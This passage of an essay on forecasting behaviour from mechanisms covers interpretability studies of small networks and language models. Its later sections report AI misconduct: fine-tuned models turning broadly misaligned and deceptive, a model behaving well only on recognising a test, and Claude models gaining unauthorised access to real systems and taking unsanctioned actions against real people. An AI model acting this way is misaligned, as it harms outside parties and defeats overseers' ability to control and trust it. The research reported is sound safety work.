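The simulation predicts both neural activity and a simple behaviour, but its inputs are activated neurons, not objects. To forecast how a fly would respond to a new sweetener, one would first have to find out which taste neurons the molecule activates, and this is also the hard part of predicting sweetness in people. The simulation leaves out hunger, hormones and spontaneous activity. An insecticide that acts on receptors throughout the brain, as neonicotinoids do in bees, would change how the neurons operate, and the wiring diagram would not show this.

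In another 2024 model, Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues fixed the connections among 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system according to the known wiring, then adjusted the cells' unknown properties until the network could detect motion. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although the training used no recordings of neurons. Much of this agreement depended on knowing both the wiring and the task.

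### Why a good fit can fail on something new

The approaches differ greatly in what an observer must collect before making a forecast.

| Approach | What it needs | What it predicts | Result on new stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to known dangers | past risk, costs of errors, the signal as the animal perceives it | behaviour | poor for small mammals when ancestry stands in for the signal |
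| Túngara frog networks | the species' own call and a plausible history | behaviour | close match to females' responses |
| Monkey V4 model | responses of each site to many images | neurons | a little over half of explainable variation, against 89% for naturalistic images |
| 2025 mouse-cortex model | hours of recordings from several mice | neurons | successful on several new kinds of stimulus |
| Simulated fly brain | complete wiring diagram and neurotransmitters | neurons and simple reflexes | about 90% of checked predictions correct |

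The percentages are not comparable, because forecasting a firing rate is a different task from forecasting whether a neuron matters for feeding. The frog networks had the least biological detail of the fitted models but still predicted the behavior of whole animals, probably because approaching a call is a single decision about a single sound.

Data from familiar conditions constrain a model only under those conditions. *Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which animals compete for food. An aggressive animal takes the food from a docile one, two docile animals share it on average, and two aggressive ones fight. If an animal gains V from the food and loses C when defeated in a fight, evolution should settle on aggression in a fraction V/C of encounters, which is half when V = 1 and C = 2.

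The population could reach this figure in several ways. Half the animals might always be aggressive, every animal might choose at random, or every animal might judge the food and adjust its behaviour. A model fitted to years of observations would give 50% aggression in each case. Now suppose that human disturbance halves the value of the food. Animals that judge the food become aggressive in only a quarter of encounters, while the others behave as before. The average payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.19 for the animals that adjust and to zero for those that choose at random. If the aggressive and docile types are fixed, the aggressive ones lose 0.125 per encounter and the docile ones gain 0.125.

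No number of further observations of the old conditions would have helped. The frog networks with different histories had the same weakness, since they all recognised the modern call but disagreed about other calls. The networks that learned to classify parentheses also had this weakness.

Disagreement between equally good models can, however, indicate which experiment to do next. In 2020 Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues took several networks that recognise handwritten digits or everyday objects and designed images on which the networks gave conflicting answers. They then asked people what they saw. The networks that had learned how images are distributed predicted people's judgements better than those that had learned only to attach labels, although none predicted them fully. A biologist with two plausible models of an animal can test them in the same way, using a stimulus,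 such as fish smell in an empty tank, for which the models predict different responses.

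## Controlled tests of predicting a neural network from its internals

Researchers can read every connection in a neural network, record every activation, train hundreds of networks that differ in only a few settings, and check a prediction by running the network on a new input. No biologist can do all of this with an animal. If knowing a mechanism lets researchers predict responses to novel options, this should be easiest to show in small networks. Several teams have made such predictions successfully. But a network's internals were not always the best guide to its behaviour, and some correct predictions relied on parts that do not seem to produce the behaviour.

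### What an attention head does

Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words, parts of words or single parentheses, and stores a list of numbers, called activations, for each one. The activations pass through a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

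A head decides how much each earlier token should contribute. In slightly simplified notation, the weight that token i gives to token j is

a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are short lists of numbers that the head computes from the activations of tokens i and j, and the sum runs over all tokens up to i. The weights add up to 1. The head mixes information from the tokens in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the activations of token i. Researchers say a head "attends" to the tokens with large weights.

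Attention weights are easier to read than most of a network's activations because they form a simple table of which tokens contributed to which. But a large weight shows only where a head took its information from, not what the information was or whether later layers used it.

### Two rules that agree on every familiar string

Li and colleagues trained their parenthesis networks to accept or reject strings, using only ones on which the counting and nesting rules agree. To see where the rules differ, it helps to keep a running total that rises by 1 at each opening mark and falls by 1 at each closing mark. The string "())(()" gives these totals:

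| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Running total | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The counting rule accepts any string whose total ends at 0, so it accepts this one. The nesting rule also requires the total never to fall below 0, so it rejects the string because of the third mark.

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers and two or four heads per layer. They also varied the random starting values, the order of the training strings and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks a network's connections during training. Every network classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The researchers then tested each network on 1,000 new strings that satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule.

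Sixty-six networks accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires, and all but five had a single layer. Twenty-eight networks, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90% of the new strings, including three that rejected all of them. Another 18 followed a third rule, which nobody had planned for. The other 158 networks did not fit any of the three rules this closely, although some leaned clearly towards one. This differs from Li and colleagues' description of rule-following as all-or-nothing.

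### Forecasting the rule from familiar strings

These networks give their answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues looked at how each head distributed its attention from that marker. Some heads separated the marks where the running total was below 0 from all the others by giving one group consistently larger weights. They looked for heads that did so on at least 80% of the familiar strings containing both kinds of mark. Such a head has no obvious use in a network that only counts, because that network's answer depends only on the final total. The researchers therefore expected networks with one of these tracking heads to apply the nesting rule to new strings.

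They were mostly right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a tracking head rejected more than half of the new strings. But about a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no tracking head. Also, only 2% of two-layer networks leaned towards counting, so a forecaster who guessed "nesting" for every two-layer network would seldom have been badly wrong, which makes the 96% less impressive.

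A fairer measure is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Information about each network | Score on randomly held-out networks | Score when a whole training setting is held out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
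| Whether it has a tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When the forecaster had already seen networks trained in the same way, the training settings alone gave better forecasts than the heads did. Li and colleagues then held out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, so the forecaster had not seen any networks trained that way. The training settings became almost useless, while the internals still helped.

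The last row of the table counts against the view that prediction requires understanding, because the forecaster needed access to the network's internals but did not need to know what they meant. The statistics in that row include the average position of the attention weights and the share that falls near the end of the string, and none of them refers to nesting. A program that had learned how these statistics relate to behaviour in other networks made slightly better predictions than those based on the heads with an intelligible role.

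### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Ablation (disabling or flattening part of a network) can show whether the tracking heads help produce the nesting rule. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removed any tracking pattern and left the rest of the network unchanged.

There were two main kinds of tracking head. Violation-detecting heads always attend to marks where the running total is below 0. Sign-matching heads attend to those marks only if the string also ends below 0, and otherwise they attend to the other marks. Networks with either kind usually applied the nesting rule. Ablation made networks with violation-detecting heads reject fewer of the new strings, as expected if the heads supported the rule. But it made networks with sign-matching heads reject more, so those heads' attention patterns had been working against the nesting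 rule even though their presence predicted it.

This result depends on how Li and colleagues classified the heads. The opposing effects appeared when they sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, ablating either kind tended to weaken nesting. Part of the reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. The finding is good evidence that a pattern can accompany a rule and work against it, but weaker evidence that the forecasts relied on such patterns.

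Nobody knows why sign-matching heads form. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are either side effects of learning to nest or useful parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt these are leftovers from early training, because weight decay should remove leftovers and the heads are more common in networks trained with it.

Ablation on familiar strings would have revealed little of this. Flattening the heads lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, and a network's change on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its change on new ones (0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A researcher who saw only the small drop could have wrongly concluded that the heads did not matter on new strings either. The networks may contain backup parts that compensate on familiar strings but fail on new ones.

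### A rule that appeared only on new strings

The 18 networks with the unplanned rule accepted a new string if its first mark was "(" and rejected it if its first mark was ")". They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, on which they scored at least 99%. The rule accepts every properly nested string, but it also accepts half of the strings that should be rejected, so it would have scored only 75%.

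All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay. They made up 60% of the networks trained that way, while every one-layer network trained with weight decay learned to count. Many of the one-layer networks that learned to count seem to have passed through a first-symbol stage during training. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, and that the network learns to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

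This explanation is plausible, but it was devised after the results were known, and the researchers did not locate the parts responsible. An observer could not have foreseen the outcome from the networks' accuracy, or from tracking heads, which one-layer networks lack. Earlier checkpoints (copies of a network saved partway through training) could have alerted an observer to the possibility, but they could not have shown which rule a network would end up with, because networks with different final rules had passed through the same stage.

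### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a network should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two were always the same word in training, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first one produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

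The researchers looked for heads that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary just before the network wrote the question. They found such a head in 59 of the 79 networks. Judging by the reported error rates, about 45 of those 59 moved the correct auxiliary in new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. A forecaster who predicted that only the networks with such a head would move the correct auxiliary would have been right about 72% of the time. Predicting that every network would do so would have been right about 67% of the time.

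The gain is small, and the reasoning behind it is weaker than it was for parentheses. In the familiar sentences, the main clause's auxiliary was also the first auxiliary, so a head that attended to it could have been following either rule. The heads' behaviour did not imply which rule a network would use on new sentences, so researchers had to compare many networks to find the link. Ablating the heads changed the networks' choices by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads also do not seem necessary for the rule.

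### Checking whether a language model solves a problem in its usual way

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger network, the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried to predict whether its answers would be correct after changes to the prompt that should not matter. The model had five tasks: identify which of two names a sentence does not repeat, judge whether a price falls within a range, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions, and follow an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter.

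Both methods begin by finding a part of the network that holds a key intermediate result. Suppose a prompt says that Anna and Ben were at the library and that Ben gave a book to someone. Anna is the name that appears only once, so the model needs to identify the first of the two names as the answer. To find where it stores this "first or second" value, researchers copy part of its activations from one prompt into another. If the copied part holds the value "first", the model should answer the second prompt with whichever name comes first in that prompt.

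*Counterfactual simulation* applies the same swap to a new prompt. The researchers copy the relevant activations into k familiar prompts that the model answered correctly, and compute

score = (number of swaps that produce the implied answer) / k

A high score suggests that the model has computed the intermediate result in its usual way, so its answer to the new prompt is probably right. *Value probing* takes less compute. A simple classifier is trained to predict the intermediate result from activations on familiar prompts, and its confidence on a new prompt is the score. An activation that falls between "first" and "second", or far from both, suggests that something has gone wrong.

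The table shows results for one change of prompt per task. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. One comparison method uses the model's confidence in its answer, with the best of four versions reported. The other is a probe, a classifier trained to recognise correct answers from activations at the end of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Model's confidence | Probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
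|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names instead of American ones | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | above 0.99 |
| Different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Example cities all in one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten tests on changed prompts and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was much less consistent. Counterfactual simulation's lead was smaller on the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks, where researchers understand only part of how the model reaches its answers.

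The probe's forecasts became worse than guessing when the researchers reworded the name task. Its score fell from 0.82 on familiar versions to 0.44. Many activations correlated with correct answers on familiar prompts, but few of them still did after the rewording.

These predictions are narrower than those about parentheses. Huang and colleagues predict whether an answer is right, but not what a wrong answer will be. Their methods also require the model to process the new prompt, and counterfactual simulation may use the model's finished answer, whereas Li and colleagues needed only familiar strings. Huang and colleagues' results are therefore closer to checking an answer before anyone has marked it than to forecasting a response to a prompt the network has not yet processed.

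The tests also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a model is right 96% of the time, many of the same method's warnings will be about correct answers, just as most of a program's "sweet" predictions can be wrong when few molecules are sweet.

### An input designed to disrupt counting

A stricter test is to use knowledge of a mechanism to design a new input and predict its effect. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, so it has to work out how full a line is, which a person can see.

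In one of their examples, each line can hold about 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, counting the space before it, so the model starts a new line. When the researchers changed the sentence so that the next word should be "tin", which would bring the line to only 46, the model continued on the same line.

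Attention heads in the model's first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. This running count lies along a curve whose shape can mostly be described with six numbers. Other heads compare the count with the length of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. The model then compares this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that holds the count with values for a different length, which changed whether the model broke the line.

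Gurnee and colleagues looked for an input that would disrupt the count by examining what the same heads do in other kinds of text. Some heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in records of code changes they sometimes attend to the symbols "@@" instead. Those symbols separate parts of the record, so a line's count may need to start there. The researchers reasoned that "@@" in ordinary prose might draw the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupt the count.

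The researchers put "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to the symbols as well as the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. The researchers had foreseen this response from a mechanism they had worked out without using this input.

To test whether any meaningless pair of characters would have the same effect, the researchers inserted 180 pairs in the same positions. Most made a new line somewhat less probable but left it as the model's top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these also looked like computer code. Pairs that diverted the counting heads' attention more tended to disrupt the line break more.

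The comparison makes the explanation more convincing, though it used variations of a single prompt. The researchers predicted the effect of "@@" but found the other disruptive pairs by trying them. To make that prediction, they needed to know not only how the model counts characters in prose but also that the same heads have another job in computer code.

### Forecasts about a maze-solving network

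An earlier project studied a network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes, and collected forecasts before publishing its results. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 area. When researchers later put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

In early 2023, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout) asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to forecast what his team had found. One question was whether the team could steer the mouse to a range of places in at least three-quarters of mazes by editing no more than 0.01% of the network's activations. Four readers put the chance between 10% and 40%.

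Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, then reported that they could often attract the mouse to a chosen place by changing one activation out of 32,768. The method worked less reliably away from the top right of the maze. They did not report whether it met the three-quarters standard, so the forecasts can't be scored definitively.

Forecasts about behaviour were easier to check. One reader gave a 90% chance that the mouse would go for the cheese more often when the cheese was closer to the top-right corner, and that distance turned out to have the strongest influence. The team had expected the mouse to choose the cheese less often when the point where it had to choose was farther from the corner. Their first analysis showed the opposite, but they later concluded that this effect was probably a statistical artefact, so the forecast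 was never properly tested.

One person who replied to Turner recommended recording the assumptions behind each forecast and what would follow if they were false. Otherwise, a forecaster who is wrong can keep a favourite assumption and blame something else. This would also have helped with several of the animal cases.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a later paper on the same network, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time. Their predictions used three distances in the maze and nothing from inside the network.

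The team based a different prediction on the network's internals. Eleven of the 128 channels (grids of activations) halfway through the network seemed to mark where the cheese was. If so, replacing their activations with those from another maze should matter only when the cheese was in a different place in that maze. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The prediction was therefore broadly right, but the channels must also carry some other information. Moving the cheese itself had a greater effect than editing all eleven channels, so the network also tracks cheese in ways the team had not found.

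### Simplified descriptions and proofs

A description of a network always leaves something out, and what it omits may matter only on new inputs. In 2023 Dan Friedman and colleagues tested this with transformers trained on nested brackets and on computer code. They simplified the networks' internal representations, for instance by keeping only the main directions in which activations varied or by grouping similar activations together. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on familiar data but less closely on new kinds of structure. Sometimes the original network handled the new inputs correctly when the simplified version failed, and sometimes the reverse.

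In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. These networks have so few possible inputs that one can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all of them, without understanding how it works. A shorter proof has to use some description of how the network works. The researchers found that more faithful descriptions gave better guarantees, but small errors they could not explain added up and weakened the guarantees. Each guarantee applies only to the inputs its proof covers.

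### Whether a predictive description must be causally true

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to reach its answer can reliably indicate how it will behave. A feature that merely accompanies correct answers on familiar prompts may stop doing so when the prompts change, as happened with the probe that fell to 0.44. Li and colleagues reply, in effect, that a description can be useful without being a true account of the model's mechanism. They compare it to genetic research linking red hair with tolerance of painkillers, where one trait can help predict the other without causing it.

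The two results are compatible because the teams predicted different things. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a network would follow, and could learn from many similar networks which internal features usually accompany each rule. Such a correlation can hold across networks even if the correlated part does nothing in any of them. Huang and colleagues predicted whether one network would answer a particular prompt correctly.

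Even so, the correlations weakened when conditions changed. The tracking heads' score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when Li and colleagues held out a whole training setting. Knowing what a part does gives some reason, beyond a past correlation, to expect the same effect elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues knew what the counting heads did, so they could design their misleading input for a single model without comparing that model with hundreds of others.

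But causal evidence from familiar inputs can also mislead. In the parenthesis networks, the effects of ablation on familiar strings did little to predict its effects on new ones. Huang and colleagues also found parts of the early layers that strongly influenced the model's answers but poorly predicted whether those answers were correct. This is probably because the model computes the intermediate results in those parts correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

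A causally true description is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good prediction. Whether to look for one depends partly on how many similar networks are available. Li and colleagues could train 270 small networks and learn which patterns went with which rule. Nobody trains hundreds of copies of a leading language model for this purpose, so predictions about a model of that size have to rely more on evidence about what its parts do.

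## Predicting what large language models do in unplanned situations

Gurnee and colleagues could design an input that disrupted a language model's line breaks because they already knew how the model counted characters. Researchers don't understand most of what large language models do in this way. When a model misreads a simple program or gives bizarre advice, researchers usually have only the conversation and some general-purpose tools for reading activations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those tools help predict how a model's behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt, and found no benefit.

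### Odd answers and the edits that change them

The researchers took thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and had a language model answer each one 30 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged behaviour that seemed unexpected, then ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case. In each experiment it edited the prompt, collected 30 new responses and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

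In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 up to one less than the first input, then adds the second input, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses contained this kind of error. After Opus renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error. With the names "upper" and "lower", about 57% did. The original names evidently misled Gemma, since "max" and "min" usually mark the ends of a range.

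Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. Each item was a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. The false claims were plausible, because Opus had considered each of those edits worth trying. The researchers also removed claims with vague causes or edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

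The main predictor was a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. It read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some trials it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. An *activation oracle* is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a free-form description of an activation. A *sparse autoencoder* splits an activation into a few labelled features from a large dictionary:

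a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here a is the activation, b is a fixed offset, each d is the direction for one feature, and each f is that feature's strength. Most strengths are zero, so there are only a few labels to read.

None of these tools alters the prompt or the activations. The researchers excluded methods that change a model's activations, such as steering and activation patching, because a predictor that used them might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

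The table gives the chance that each predictor ranked a true claim above a false one; guessing would score 0.5. Models from two other companies also made predictions, to check whether the result was specific to Opus.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
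| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions clearly worse. The tools also did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Having another Claude model spend a night optimising each tool's instructions and settings did not help either.

### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did take the tools into account. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly toward predicting that the edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

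Karvonen and colleagues think the tools leave out the causal link. The tools' outputs usually mention both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they explicitly stated that one causes the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. For example, Gemma once looked up a streamer called "xqc" for a user who had not named anyone, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. From the conversation alone, Opus leaned toward the right answer, that changing the default would change the behaviour. After the natural-language autoencoder produced descriptions of famous streamers, Opus switched to the wrong answer.

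The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a quirk into a model and investigators tried to discover it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such narrow training strongly biases a model's activations, so simple tools can identify the subject of the training. If researchers have taught a model to keep a word secret, that word may show up in its activations even when it appears nowhere in the conversation. When behaviour occurs naturally, its cause is usually already in the prompt, so it does not stand out in the activations.

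Samuel Marks, who supervised the study, still expects the tools to be useful where experiments on the prompt are difficult. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the study, Marks gives the example of a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test, but does not write this down. Marks may be right, but the tools' answers are hard to check in such cases, and success in cases that are easier to check would have been a good reason to trust the tools. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

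The tools might also be good for suggesting explanations that nobody has thought of, but in four published cases, language models could often guess the explanation without them. In each case, a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models, without the explanation, and asked for five guesses. The published explanation was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case.

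### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they used the experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B learned from about 37,000 claims, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B learned from about 40,000 from experiments it had run on itself. On new claims, both scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, even when the conversations came from a different source.

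The trained models also had to predict whether removing a hint would change their answer, although their training had not covered hints. Removing the hint would change the answer in half of the cases. The accuracies below are calculated from the reported error rates and are correct to within about a percentage point.

| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
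| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion on a moral question | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, suggested exam answer | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion on a moral question | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, suggested exam answer | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training helped every time, but it produced a better predictor than Opus only once. Qwen3.5-397B still answered "no" too often, so these figures understate how well it could rank the cases.

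To test whether access to its own internal state helps a model predict itself better than an outsider can, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, on the same claims about Qwen3-8B. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did. The improvement therefore seems to come from the record of past experiments rather than from access to internal state.

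Asking for a full explanation was less reliable. The researchers trained the models to explain their own behavior, then gave those explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. This helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because many of the explanations were specific, confident and wrong.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tests whether a model's internals can predict something narrower. Entrants receive a difficult mathematics problem that a model has solved correctly, and must judge whether the model would still succeed on altered versions. In early trials, a classifier based on the model's activations was right 58% of the time (with a margin of error of 7.5 points), and one based on signs of the model's confidence was right 69% of the time (10 points). Guessing would be right 50% of the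 time, so the first method may be hardly better than chance.

### The unexpected effects of insecure code

All these predictions concern a model whose training is finished. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised set of examples, can change behaviour in ways that are much harder to predict. In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. On subjects unrelated to code, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

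In their conference slides, Betley and colleagues call this "a coincidental discovery". They had been studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour, and when they asked the fine-tuned model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No".

Owain Evans, who led the work, said in a statement quoted by Boing Boing (2025) that researchers surveyed beforehand had found the results "highly surprising", especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The researchers had rated how surprising they would find each of a long list of possible results, in which the real ones were mixed with other plausible ones. Evans also told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. Some people later said that the result was obvious, but the survey is much better evidence than what people remember having expected. It was small, however, and rating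 a result as surprising is not quite the same as predicting the opposite.

Quanta Magazine (2025) suggests that the model had grouped insecure code with other harmful material from its training, such as texts about Nazis and murder. This is plausible, but before the experiment the same facts could have supported a different prediction. Insecure code is common and usually accidental, so fine-tuning might only have made the model write careless code. The broad misbehaviour was therefore unforeseeable in early 2025. The result also fits the conclusion of the ice cream argument, since people who had chosen every training example still did not know what the model would do.

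### Persona features and new training data

In June 2025 Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning. They found several features that had become more active, including one they called "toxic persona". In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a fine-tuned model reduced them, so it seems to be part of the cause of the misalignment. It also helped to distinguish misaligned models from others, but only after the fine-tuning.

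Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues came closer to a forecast later that summer. They instructed a model to display a trait, such as malice, and then to avoid it. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions gave them a direction v, which they called a persona vector. To assess a set of training examples before using it, they calculated

D = average of (a_training − a_own) · v

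Here a_training is the activation for the response in a training example, and a_own is the activation for the response the model would have given to the same prompt. A large D means the examples lie further toward the trait than the model's usual answers. Fine-tuning on sets with a higher D generally shifted the model further toward the trait.

This forecast used the model's internals, and it worked even for data with no obvious connection to the trait, such as flawed answers to mathematics problems. But the method covers only traits that someone has thought to define. After Betley and colleagues had shown that narrow training could have broad effects, Chen and colleagues chose malice, flattery and the invention of facts. They also worked with fairly small open-weight models.

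Fine-tuned models misbehave much more on some questions than on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. This could help developers decide where to look for misalignment. In an updated account of their work, listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Betley and colleagues still call for a science that can predict when training will cause misalignment.

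### Models that acted on real systems during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had seen milder forms of the same problems, such as biased reasoning and reckless persistence, so some misbehaviour of this kind was foreseeable. But it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Nobody had thought of that combination, as with the beetles and the beer bottles.

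The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic had taken these statements largely at face value. If they explained the behaviour, evidence that the systems were real should have stopped it. Researchers tested this by replaying parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point in the incident, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped its original course of action, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

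Written reasoning was a better guide to the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7. The model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission, so the researchers correctly predicted that further evidence that the company was real would make no difference. The model acted against the target in 69% of unaltered replays and 67% of those with the added evidence. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were limited to reading information. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

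Anthropic also found that when Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. A natural-language autoencoder suggested that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called it simulated. In follow-up interviews, the autoencoder gave a consistent sign of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers.

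These readings may mean the model had doubts it did not express. But natural-language autoencoders can invent things. A phrase such as "building a justification" may also only describe the text the model was writing, which did argue for continuing. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own and trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more.

Researchers took all the readings after the incidents. To predict the incidents, they would have had to notice something in the model's activations during ordinary tests and infer what it would do in an exercise like this one. Anthropic reports no such prediction. The altered replays were more informative about what would have changed the model's behaviour, but they also required an incident to replay.

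In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) found in replays that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

Newer Claude models behaved better in both organisations' tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the organisations disagree about why. The models may have learned better conduct, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Both explanations fit the same observations but imply different behaviour in a new situation, as with the two sorts of prey in the pond. Marks hopes activation-reading tools will eventually help to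 answer this kind of question.

### Whether running the model is the only way to know

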